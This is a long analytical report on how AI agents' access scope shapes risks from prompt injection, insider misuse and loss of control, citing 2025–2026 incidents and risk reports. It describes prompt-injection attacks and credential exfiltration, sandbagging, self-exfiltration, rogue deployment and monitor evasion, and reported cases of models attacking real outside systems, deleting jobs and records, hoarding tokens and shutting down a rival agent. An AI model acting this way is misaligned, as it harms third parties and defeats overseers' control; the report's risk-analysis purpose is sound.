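| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 | 9.5% |
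| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

Opus 4.8's single-attempt result looks worse than Opus 4.7's only because the tests differ. On the 15-attempt test, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, ten times the rate for Opus 5. The choice of model can therefore greatly change the likelihood of a hijack.

Anthropic found no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios for browser agents, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if real attacks resembled the tests, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (3/129, by the rule of thumb for trials without a failure). Developers are difficult to compare because they publish different information. When VentureBeat compared four of them, only Anthropic had published attack success rates for repeated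 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

### An employee runs a stranger's prompt

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had run a ready-made prompt after receiving an email that looked like a colleague's request to do so. Most of the prompt described routine setup work, but the steps included sending out the credentials.

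The 96% success rate isn't comparable with the 0.1% on the benchmark. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they measure how reliably that prompt worked once someone ran it. They provide little evidence about how many employees would fall for the email.

Anthropic explains that its defences in the model rely on what the user wants. In this case the instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. An approval prompt might not have helped either, because the email had fooled the person who had to answer it. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. That may be a little generous to the model, since a careful contractor might have asked why a setup task involved sending credentials anywhere, but a company can't count on every contractor or model to ask.

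Limits on files and network access would have worked because they don't depend on anyone's judgement of the request. If Claude can't read the credentials, it can't send them, and if it can't contact unknown addresses, the transfer fails.

Network limits have to be narrow as well. Claude Cowork could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. An outside report showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's key and instructions to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter let the upload through because it checked the destination but not whose authority the request used, a problem close to Hardy's. Anthropic's fix lets through only requests that carry the session's own token.

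### Borrowing the agent's access

An employee can misuse an agent's access without hijacking it if the agent already takes their instructions. Suppose a research team shares an agent in its chat channel, and the agent's service account can read experiment logs, unreleased safety results and a folder of salaries. A new contractor in the channel is allowed to read only the logs. If the contractor asks the agent to summarize the salary folder, the server checks the agent's account and returns the files. This removes the separation the company set up between the contractor and the payroll staff. The Tymshare customer reached the billing file in much the same way.

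Let *U* be the user's permissions and *A* the agent's. If the agent does whatever the user asks, the user can in effect use *U* ∪ *A*, which is everything that either of them can reach. The user's gain is *A* − *U*. A company can prevent this gain by restricting the agent to

*U* ∩ *A*

which contains only the permissions that both have. In a shared channel the agent should use only what every reader may see, because its answer goes to all of them. In a large channel with contractors in it, that may leave very little.

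Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend. An agent that inherits an employee's permissions gives that employee no new access, but anyone who hijacks it can use everything in the employee's account. Giving the agent a small account of its own limits what a hijacker can reach, but everyone who can message the agent gains access to whatever that account contains. Restricting the agent to permissions that both its own account and the user have addresses both problems. However, it also rules out some of the work that makes a shared agent attractive, such as answering a question from a document that the person asking can't open.

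A dishonest employee who goes through an agent leaves a written request, which is better evidence than a record that someone opened a folder. But each request may look harmless by itself. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, attackers have used compromised accounts or keys against customers' own systems, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by examining multiple requests together.

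### Models without their usual safeguards

The damage an insider can do also depends on what the model will help with. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for things like malware on its released models, but it gives some outside testers models with reduced cyber safeguards. A person with such a model has less need to disguise a harmful request.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) offers weak evidence that safeguards reduce misuse. The malicious operations it describes, which ran from December 2025 to August 2026, all used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found none that used Fable or Mythos, which have strong safeguards against harmful cyber work. The evidence is weak because attackers may have had less access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

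From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors rate and test models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to models without this safeguard. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic now thinks a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

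When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and other users had typed during those months. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

- Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, accounted for 757.
- Deliberate attempts to test the model's defences accounted for 378.
- The other 62 had neither explanation.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

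This is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the rest. An attacker who took a job testing the model's defences would have asked dangerous questions as part of the work, so their conversations would have been among the 378. Even though the sample of 30 was clean, up to about a tenth of such conversations could have been a problem. The Next Web doesn't mention a similar review of the 757 conversations from Anthropic's own teams, which would have included any misuse by an employee.

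A few contractors also deliberately went beyond their assigned work. They exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to reach other models, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach model weights, customer data or the core network. A key that worked only for the models they were supposed to test would have been much less useful to them.

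In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's systems. The two accounts may describe the same breach, but neither outlet connects them.

### Leaders with the best model

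A company's leaders decide what an agent may do, so they don't have to trick it or borrow its account to misuse it. In their report on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues argue that this control could let a few people gain enormous power without anyone outside the company noticing.

Stix and colleagues argue that when an AI company automates the work of its AI researchers, who are its scarcest and most valuable workers, it gets better models, which can then automate more of that work. The leading company may therefore pull further ahead, and it has a reason to keep its best model to itself. In time it might have analytical and strategic abilities that rival a state's, with none of a democracy's checks. If there are no checks inside the company either, they think a small group, or even one person, could use the models to overthrow a government.

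A company leader who wanted to use the company's computers for political ends would normally need engineers to start the jobs and administrators to hide the records, and any of them could refuse or go to the press. If AI agents already have broad permissions to do this work, the leader needs fewer people to cooperate. The models might refuse too, but the company trains them and could train them to comply.

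All of this requires a large lead, and the leads that outsiders know about are small. thezvi estimates that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is only about a month ahead, though he suspects that the index behind this estimate understates the lead. A month seems far too short to overpower a state. Anthropic says that AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The size of the lead is uncertain, however, because Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detect improvements. Axios quotes the company as saying that this makes it less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments.

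Keeping a model private is also poor evidence of bad intentions. thezvi suggests that Model 2 may be specialized for internal tasks, or that Anthropic may worry that a release would be dangerous or would speed up its competitors. Releasing it would give outsiders more opportunities for misuse. Stix and colleagues concede that, as of April 2025, there was no public evidence on whether companies use internal models with little scrutiny. They describe what could happen without checks and don't claim that any company is planning a coup.

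They recommend that companies give people different levels of access according to need, set up an oversight board for internal deployment, and tell selected government agencies what their internal models can do. Other industries offer precedents. Rules on dangerous pathogens, for example, restrict who inside an organization may handle them, whether or not a product ever reaches the market. But an oversight board would do little to restrain a chief executive who can dismiss it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is partly meant to provide an independent check on the company, can order an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

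An agent with wide access can sometimes expose what a company's leaders would rather leave out of a report. Before publishing a risk report, Anthropic let a copy of Mythos 5 read internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model returned a review that called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an important incident, and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level. An outsider with only the report could not have found any of this. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, trained it and decided to publish its criticisms, so leaders with something to hide could have skipped the exercise.

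### What narrower permissions change

Narrower access mostly reduces the damage a hijacked agent can do. A planted instruction that works once in 1,000 attempts will work about as often on an agent that can read one repository as on an agent that can read 50, but the attacker gets only the one repository. Hijacking becomes less likely only if the company also limits how much untrusted text the agent reads. For example, if 100 bug reports each contain an attack with an independent 0.1% chance of success, an agent that reads ten of them has about a 1% chance of being hijacked, compared with 9.5% for an agent that reads them all. A company can't cut this reading very much, because an agent that fixes bugs has to read bug reports.

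Narrowing an AI agent's access can rule out some misuse by dishonest employees. If a company removes a shared agent's access to the salary folder, a dishonest contractor can no longer use the agent to see salaries. The restriction doesn't stop a payroll clerk who can open the folder directly.

Narrower permissions may not reduce the likelihood of misuse by a developer's leaders, or the damage it causes, because leaders set the permissions and can widen them again. A limit restrains leaders only if changing it requires the consent of someone they can't overrule or dismiss, and if that person would find out about a change made without their consent.

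## How does the scope of access affect loss of control?

An agent can do harm with its permissions even if no one directs it to. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes three ways this could begin. The model might pursue a dangerous goal persistently, pursue one only in certain situations, or make an innocent mistake when the stakes are high. Anthropic's tests mostly found the milder problem of a model being too eager to finish its task.

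An agent with broad permissions can disable oversight simply because it is eager to finish a task. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make sure a training run finishes by morning. The run keeps failing for lack of memory, and the agent notices that a monitoring program on the same machines uses a lot of it. If the agent's account can stop that program, the agent may do so. The run then finishes, but nobody has a record of what any agent on the cluster did that night. A model trying to escape monitoring would have used the same permission to do the same thing. Without that permission, neither model could have stopped the program directly.

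Access therefore matters at the intermediate steps on a path to loss of control. A model whose aim conflicts with its developer's finds something it can access that serves that aim, and uses it to alter research, code or its own restrictions. If nobody notices in time, the change can make the next one easier. Anthropic likewise treats sabotage as an intermediate step that creates the conditions for a later catastrophe.

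The company's August *Risk Report* adds up the risk from three sources, according to thezvi: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The total is

risk = Σ *p* × *h* × *u*

where, for each source, *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi accepts the formula as a matter of accounting but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

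Narrow access lowers *h*, because the agent can reach less, and often *u*, because a longer route to the same harm gives people more chances to notice. It could also lower *p*, because, as thezvi points out, having enough leverage to gain a lot from bad behaviour could be what triggers it. A model might then behave well for a year with read-only access and badly in the first week that it can edit its own restrictions. In that case, a good record under narrow permissions would be poor evidence of how the model would behave under broad ones.

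### Eight pathways and the permissions they need

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 describes eight pathways to catastrophic harm in terms of what the model would do. The permissions in this table are inferred from those descriptions.

| Pathway | What the model would do | Permissions it would need | Do some agents need these for their work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | None beyond the research task itself | Yes |
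| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Tamper with a few important experiments, or plant costly bugs | Write access to experiment code, data or results | Yes |
| Code backdoors | Plant security flaws that later models could find and use | The right to propose code that a reviewer then accepts | Yes |
| Poisoned training data | Write examples that give a successor model certain goals | Write access to training data | Yes |
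| Self-exfiltration | Copy model weights to an outside server and run there | Read access to weights and a way to send large files out | Rarely |
| Persistent rogue deployment | Keep a copy of itself running inside the company with fewer safeguards | The right to start jobs on AI chips, or privileged access to a model | Sometimes |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Use similar methods at a company that uses Claude | Whatever that company grants | Varies |
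| Decision sabotage in governments | Slant the information that reaches officials | Read access to documents and the right to draft summaries or advice | Yes |

Five of the eight need only permissions that some agents must have to do their jobs, but a company can still avoid giving all of those permissions to the same agent. For example, an agent that writes safety experiments doesn't need to edit training data, and an agent that produces training data doesn't need to propose infrastructure code.

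Anthropic also rates how often the model would have to misbehave and how hard the hardest step would be. Sandbagging needs a great many simple actions, whereas self-exfiltration needs a few difficult ones. The number of actions matters because each one may alert somebody. If each has an independent chance *q* of doing so, the chance that *n* actions all go unnoticed is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* = 5%, for example, a model that needs two actions goes unnoticed 90% of the time, while one that needs 50 goes unnoticed only 8% of the time. Narrow permissions can increase the number of actions a model needs, because it has to obtain access before using it. This benefit shrinks if the model can tell which actions people are likely to check, because the chances of being noticed are then no longer independent and the model can choose actions that are less likely to be checked.

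Restricted access plays a small part in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic rates limits on network traffic as a moderate protection against backdoors, and gives the same rating to restricted access in governments, which it expects to use Claude more cautiously than Anthropic does. But it rates the extra security around model weights as only a weak protection against self-exfiltration, and it lists no limit on access among its protections against sabotage of its safety research. For all eight pathways, it relies moderately or strongly on evidence that Opus 4.6 isn't inclined to act in these ways. If that evidence is wrong, limits on access would have to provide more protection than Anthropic's ratings suggest they can.

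Part of Anthropic's case on self-exfiltration is that an escaped Opus 4.6 wouldn't achieve much, because it would have trouble paying for computing power and could shut down through its own technical errors. Anthropic even says that the benefit of catching such an attempt arguably outweighs the damage if one succeeded. thezvi rejects this argument for the company's newer Model 2, whose escape he expects would be quite bad. The disagreement is partly about capability, and the argument made for Opus 4.6 will apply less to later models as they get better at long tasks.

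A rogue deployment inside the company gets less attention than an escape, but Anthropic considers it harder to guard against in one respect, because a single successful launch could have serious consequences and so monitoring is only a weak protection. Staff who manage computing capacity might notice expensive chips running work nobody had requested. But a rogue launch would be harder to spot if the agent legitimately started dozens of experiments a day than if it had no permission to start any.

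### Granted and effective access

Granted access is the set of permissions on an agent's account. Effective access, which Parkinson and colleagues call effective authority, also includes what the agent can do by combining permissions, using credentials it comes across, or asking other agents and people for help. To work it out, start with the granted set *G*₀ and repeatedly add whatever the agent could obtain by using what it already has:

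*G*ₙ₊₁ = *G*ₙ ∪ {anything obtainable through *G*ₙ}

A model's effective access is everything it can reach by starting with the access it was granted and repeatedly using what it has to obtain more, until it can obtain nothing further. This may be much larger than the granted access. A more capable model can obtain more, so effective access can grow while the permissions stay the same.

This happened with Anthropic's incident-response agent, which could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents but had no permission to change code. Before approving it, Clinton and his team asked what untrusted content it would read, what it could do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether they could see its actions. They concluded that it would read no untrusted content, because an attacker would have needed an insider or a compromised account to plant anything in Anthropic's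 logs and Slack messages. The worst damage they could think of was a minor leak of log lines.

In November 2025 Anthropic moved the incident-response agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause in a stack trace (the list of operations under way when a program fails), which completed its assignment. The responsible engineer hadn't arrived, and the agent considered in its written reasoning whether it could fix the problem itself. It had no permission to change code, but it could send Slack messages, and it asked another internal agent for a fix. That agent, which was similar to Claude Tag, could write code and submit it for review. It wrote a fix and opened a pull request, which a person reviewed before the fix went into production.

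The agent used only permissions it had, and Clinton doesn't report that it broke any rules. But the team had based its estimate of the possible damage on the access it had granted the agent. After the upgrade, Opus 4.5 was capable enough to notice that it could get code written by asking another agent. This meant the agent could effectively propose code changes, even though its permissions hadn't changed.

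Clinton later judged that the worst outcome of the new route would be a code change containing a line from the production logs, which seems to understate the risk. A tired engineer might approve a seriously flawed fix during an outage, and the flawed code would then run with the permissions of the service it was meant to repair. Human review kept production outside the agent's effective access only to the extent that the reviewer would have rejected a bad change.

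This wasn't loss of control, since people could have stopped the fix at any point and had no reason to want to. But a model with worse aims could have sent the same message. A company could look for such routes before each upgrade by running the new model with the old permissions in a sealed copy of its systems. The copy would have to include the other agents, because testing the incident-response agent alone would not have revealed what it did.

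Messages between agents also affect how a problem could spread. In February, Anthropic argued that if something triggered misalignment in one copy of Opus 4.6, that copy would struggle to spread it to others. It could push code or send internal messages, but automatic systems or employees monitor these plain-text channels. If the information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably see it. By July, however, Clinton described conversations between agents in chat channels as the norm. People still follow those channels, but an odd message from one agent to another stands out less when agents often message each other.

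Anthropic also expects not to give Opus 4.6 higher security permissions than a single employee has, unless it adds further safeguards. This is a sensible limit on one agent's account, but it doesn't limit what many agents with different accounts can do together, which the company needs to know.

### Do models stay within their scope?

Anthropic reports "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Opus 4.6 when staff used it before its release, meaning that the model went after credentials to get its work done. In rare cases in Anthropic's tests, the model also sent emails that nobody had authorized. Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce such behaviour. Better instructions helped with coding, but not when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. By some measures Opus 4.6 was still better than earlier models at following instructions, and it was less likely to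 take directly destructive actions.

Anthropic attributes the token-seeking to eagerness to complete assigned tasks and thinks it unlikely to contribute to any of the eight pathways. This explanation fits what the company observed, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide the behaviour from anyone who could read the model's reasoning. But the explanation is more reassuring about the model's aims than about its access, because an agent that has collected an extra token can reach more than its administrator intended, whatever its reason for collecting it. An outsider who later hijacks the agent could use that token, and so could the agent itself if an unusual situation brings out worse behaviour.

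The model wasn't very good at acting in secret. In the SHADE-Arena test, researchers told it to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, and 16% of the time when it had no chance to reason first. Anthropic concludes that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly get caught over many attempts. This is reassuring about sabotage that takes many steps, but less so about an irreversible action, where succeeding one time in six might be enough.

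More recent models have gone further outside their instructions in tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, in a fully simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target trusts, so it is an extreme case of effective access exceeding granted access.

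The figures count completed attacks, which depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. Astra's rate, nearly five times Sol's, could therefore reflect greater willingness to leave its scope, greater skill or both. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, for example, Sol would have succeeded in about one attempt in five and Astra in nearly all of them. For a company deciding on permissions, the cause matters less than the result, because Astra may be able to exploit any weakness in a restriction that Sol tested only feebly.

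*Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese ITmedia article on Anthropic's August report, says researchers placed several Claude agents in a shared workspace where they competed for resources and ratings, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. The article adds that Anthropic has become more concerned that models will use whatever permissions they find in their environment and make their actions harder for monitors to see.

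OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Such a failure matters at least as much for a developer's own network as for customers, because a new model reaches that network first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four unplanned cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real outside systems.

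In all these tests, the model may have recognized that it was being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic admits its models may recognize evaluations more consistently, and understand how people monitor them better, than researchers believe. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would at work, or worse if it treats the simulated targets as part of a game. The 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what Astra would do with real permissions.

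### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". When it assessed Mythos Preview, it kept the rating at very low but said the risk was higher than before. It had observed that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively concealed what they were doing. The Next Web reports that on 14 August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

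No single event explains the change from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks its main arguments still support "very low" but chose "low" because it has become less certain of them. ITmedia attributes the change to the models' behaviour in tests. Both explanations can be true, because a model that deceives its evaluators, even in an artificial test, gives its developer a reason to trust the evaluations less.

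Much of the August argument depends on the claim that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason and act harmfully without leaving visible signs. Anthropic concedes that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. Its safeguards are therefore less independent than they appear. If a model could plan without writing anything down, both the safety tests and the monitoring would be weaker, and limits on access would be among the few protections left.

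Outside reviewers have broadly accepted the ratings. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the report on Opus 4.6 generally clear, though METR wanted more analysis in places. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. His own objection is that Anthropic knew the eight pathways when it designed its answers, so good answers to them are weak evidence about a danger that nobody has listed.

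The ratings also depend on how models are currently used. In the February reports, Anthropic judges that serious harm from sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior engineers do. How plausible would depend on the models' goals and how well people monitored them. So a developer that widens its agents' permissions while reducing review can't rely on a "low" rating it reached under tighter conditions.

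### Harm through the assigned work

Least privilege limits an agent to the permissions its task needs, but the agent can still do harm with those permissions alone.

An agent could mislead a company about a safeguard without exceeding its permitted access. Suppose a research team asks an agent to test whether a new safeguard stops models from leaking passwords, and the agent can only read one set of test cases and write to one results file. It could still choose the easier cases, leave out a few failures and report that the safeguard works. The company might then put the safeguard on every internal agent and relax other precautions because of it.

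Flawed code raises the same problem, though a company has more ways to catch it. Anthropic reviews code that affects security more consistently than early research code, and automatic tests can check that two machines that shouldn't be able to communicate still can't. No comparable test exists for a suggested hypothesis or an interpretation of an ambiguous result, and Anthropic expects its monitoring to be less effective in those cases.

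Sandbagging is even harder to recognize. The model would only have to write slow code, pursue unpromising ideas or spend too long on a bug, all of which also happen in honest research. Anthropic estimated in February that sandbagging would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, because people took part in every critical step. Even within that limit, a two-week experiment could take eight weeks, and a safeguard meant for the next model might arrive after that model was already in use. Anthropic expects this estimate to become less reliable as it automates more of its safety research. It is also not confident that it would notice a model doing unusually badly at safety work, because research areas differ so much in difficulty.

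Restrictions on access can help a little even here. The agent that builds a safeguard shouldn't be able to edit the test used to evaluate it, and a company can assign that test to a different model. Poisoning a successor's training data would take far more text than one agent produces in a single session, so limiting how much any one agent contributes makes an isolated failure less dangerous. But dividing the work limits the damage much less if every copy has the same flaw. In that case, a company has to repeat important experiments independently and avoid relying heavily on any one result. Anthropic says it already tries to do this, mainly because honest mistakes can mislead its researchers too.

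### Will limits on access keep working?

The best argument for restricting access now is that a company can do it without knowing the model's goals. Nobody can yet establish those goals by inspecting the model, and tests become harder to interpret when the model may recognize them. But a company can deny an agent access to weights today, which protects the company whether the model is eager, hijacked or scheming. Stix and colleagues make a similar case for their framework. Clinton gives the example of a company worried about its production database. It can remove the delete command from the agent's list of tools, and he says the agent will then never try to use it.

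Clinton makes an exception for agents with a web browser or a command line, which might delete the database through an engineer's existing login instead. Many agents at an AI company need a command line, so the list of tools is often the least important limit on what they can do.

The opposing view is that such limits work only while models are too weak to get around them. Anthropic's February argument supports this view to some extent, because it relied heavily on what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. None of the 16 staff Anthropic surveyed thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, but the company already called its case on this point more tenuous than for any previous model. By August it had models that scored noticeably higher on its measure of how well a model can substitute for researchers. Human skill may be enough to defeat some controls.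 METR (2026) reports that the researcher who took the place of a model to test Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

Anthropic names some developments that would undermine its February assessment. One is that a model of similar ability proves able to plant a lasting backdoor undetected. Another is that a model works in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applies and fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see what it does. The second condition depends much more on the company's choices than on the model's skill. Even if models stopped improving, a developer could make its limits useless by granting exceptions until few people knew what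 its agents were doing.

Both views are partly right because they tend to concern different kinds of limit. Some restrictions work only if the model doesn't notice a way around them, such as a written rule against using a password stored in a file. These fail as models improve, as the incident-response agent showed with a harmless example. Other restrictions keep sensitive information out of the agent's environment. In one Anthropic product, a separate program adds the credentials for outside services to each request after it leaves the agent's temporary environment, so even a stronger model can't copy them from there. It may still find a flaw in that program, and Anthropic's newest models are very good at finding software flaws, so this kind of limit also weakens over time, though more slowly.

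Restricting access is therefore most useful against self-exfiltration and rogue deployment, because few agents need the permissions that make them possible and a single success could be hard to reverse. It helps least against sandbagging and slanted advice, because a model can do both with only the permissions its assigned work requires. For the pathways in between, such as backdoors and poisoned data, narrow permissions mainly force a model to take more steps and get its work past more people. The protection this gives depends on whether those people, or the programs that help them, would notice the sabotage.

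## What do the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show?

The AI agents that did damage in 2025 and 2026 got their access in different ways. Some inherited it from the person who started them. Others had access that nobody meant to give them, because someone had set up their environment incorrectly. A few got past a boundary that their developer had built to contain them. A company can withdraw access that it knowingly gave, but it has to find an accidental opening before it can close it. If an agent can break through a boundary, the company has to build a stronger one, whatever permissions the agent formally has.

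### The deleted jobs at Anthropic

An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic disclosed the case in section 5.2.5 of its August risk report, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes it in some detail.

Nobody had chosen to let the sub-agents skip approval prompts for this task. The main agent started them with that setting because it was following old instructions that nobody had gone back to check. Anthropic also wasn't logging this employee's use of AI, and its automatic monitoring didn't cover the main agent or the sub-agents.

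Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this. Missing jobs are hard to overlook, but if the sub-agent had copied sensitive files instead, every job would have kept running and the monitoring would have had no record of the copying.

Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the damage. An agent that manages its own jobs needs permission to stop them, but not to stop anyone else's. Many cluster systems can enforce this limit for each account. But the limit protects less when an agent uses a person's account. If the sub-agents used the employee's login, the system would have let them delete any job the employee had started. Giving each agent its own account would solve that problem.

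Anthropic reports that it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the prompts. These controls make a careless deletion less likely, but once somebody approves a request, the agent can still delete whatever its account allows. According to the passage thezvi quotes, when the report came out, Anthropic's monitoring still didn't cover "all employees and all usage within clusters with very sensitive resources".

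### The outage at Amazon

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon denied that AI was the cause, blaming "misconfigured access controls" and saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through a manual action.

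Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers also made their changes without a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Both accounts appear in the newspaper's story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

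Amazon and its critics disagree about the cause of the outage, but on either account the engineer's permissions were broad enough to take down a running service. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have caused the same outage. The dispute is over how likely that was, since an engineer might never have thought of deleting a whole environment to fix a fault. Either way, an account that could edit the environment but not delete it would probably have prevented the outage.

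According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee spoke of "at least two production outages" after engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". The other outage involved a different tool, Amazon Q Developer, and Amazon says it didn't affect a customer-facing service. AWS then introduced mandatory peer review and more staff training, according to Particle News, a news aggregator and therefore a weak source. Peer review restores the check by a second person but doesn't reduce the agent's permissions.

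Companies that use AI agents but don't develop them have had similar accidents. In 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin said that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during an experiment. Replit's chief executive called this "unacceptable" and said the data had been restored. Ticong's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* compares this with a later case at a company called PocketOS. It recommends that access tokens carry only the permissions a task requires, and that irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in, so either limit has to be in place before the agent starts.

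### The connection that nobody closed

Anthropic tests the hacking ability of new models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. In four incidents, Claude broke into real systems belonging to outside organizations. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but Anthropic found that a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that released models have.

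- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped when it realized that they were real.
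- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Each exercise required only a connection to the practice machine. The models could also reach the open internet but had not been given permission to use it, although the prompts were rather vague about what was permitted. "You have no internet access" describes the environment without forbidding anything, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

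Clearer rules would have helped more with some models than with others. Anthropic reran parts of the sessions with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 continued its attack significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 behaved much as before when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

These experiments helped change Anthropic's view of what caused the incidents. On 30 July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that the models pursued the task recklessly. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

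The incidents are good evidence for technical limits over written ones. Anthropic says they wouldn't have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. A closed connection would have protected the outside organizations whether a model was making an honest mistake or knew what it was doing, and Anthropic still can't say with confidence which was true of Mythos 5.

Nobody stopped the models at the time, even though each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. Anthropic began looking for such incidents only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The January case was not found until August, when Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet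 access, and found no further cases as serious.

Later in July the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access. It ran one challenge 122 times with several models. According to the blogger's account of the August report, a model took autonomous action against real targets in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating to "low".

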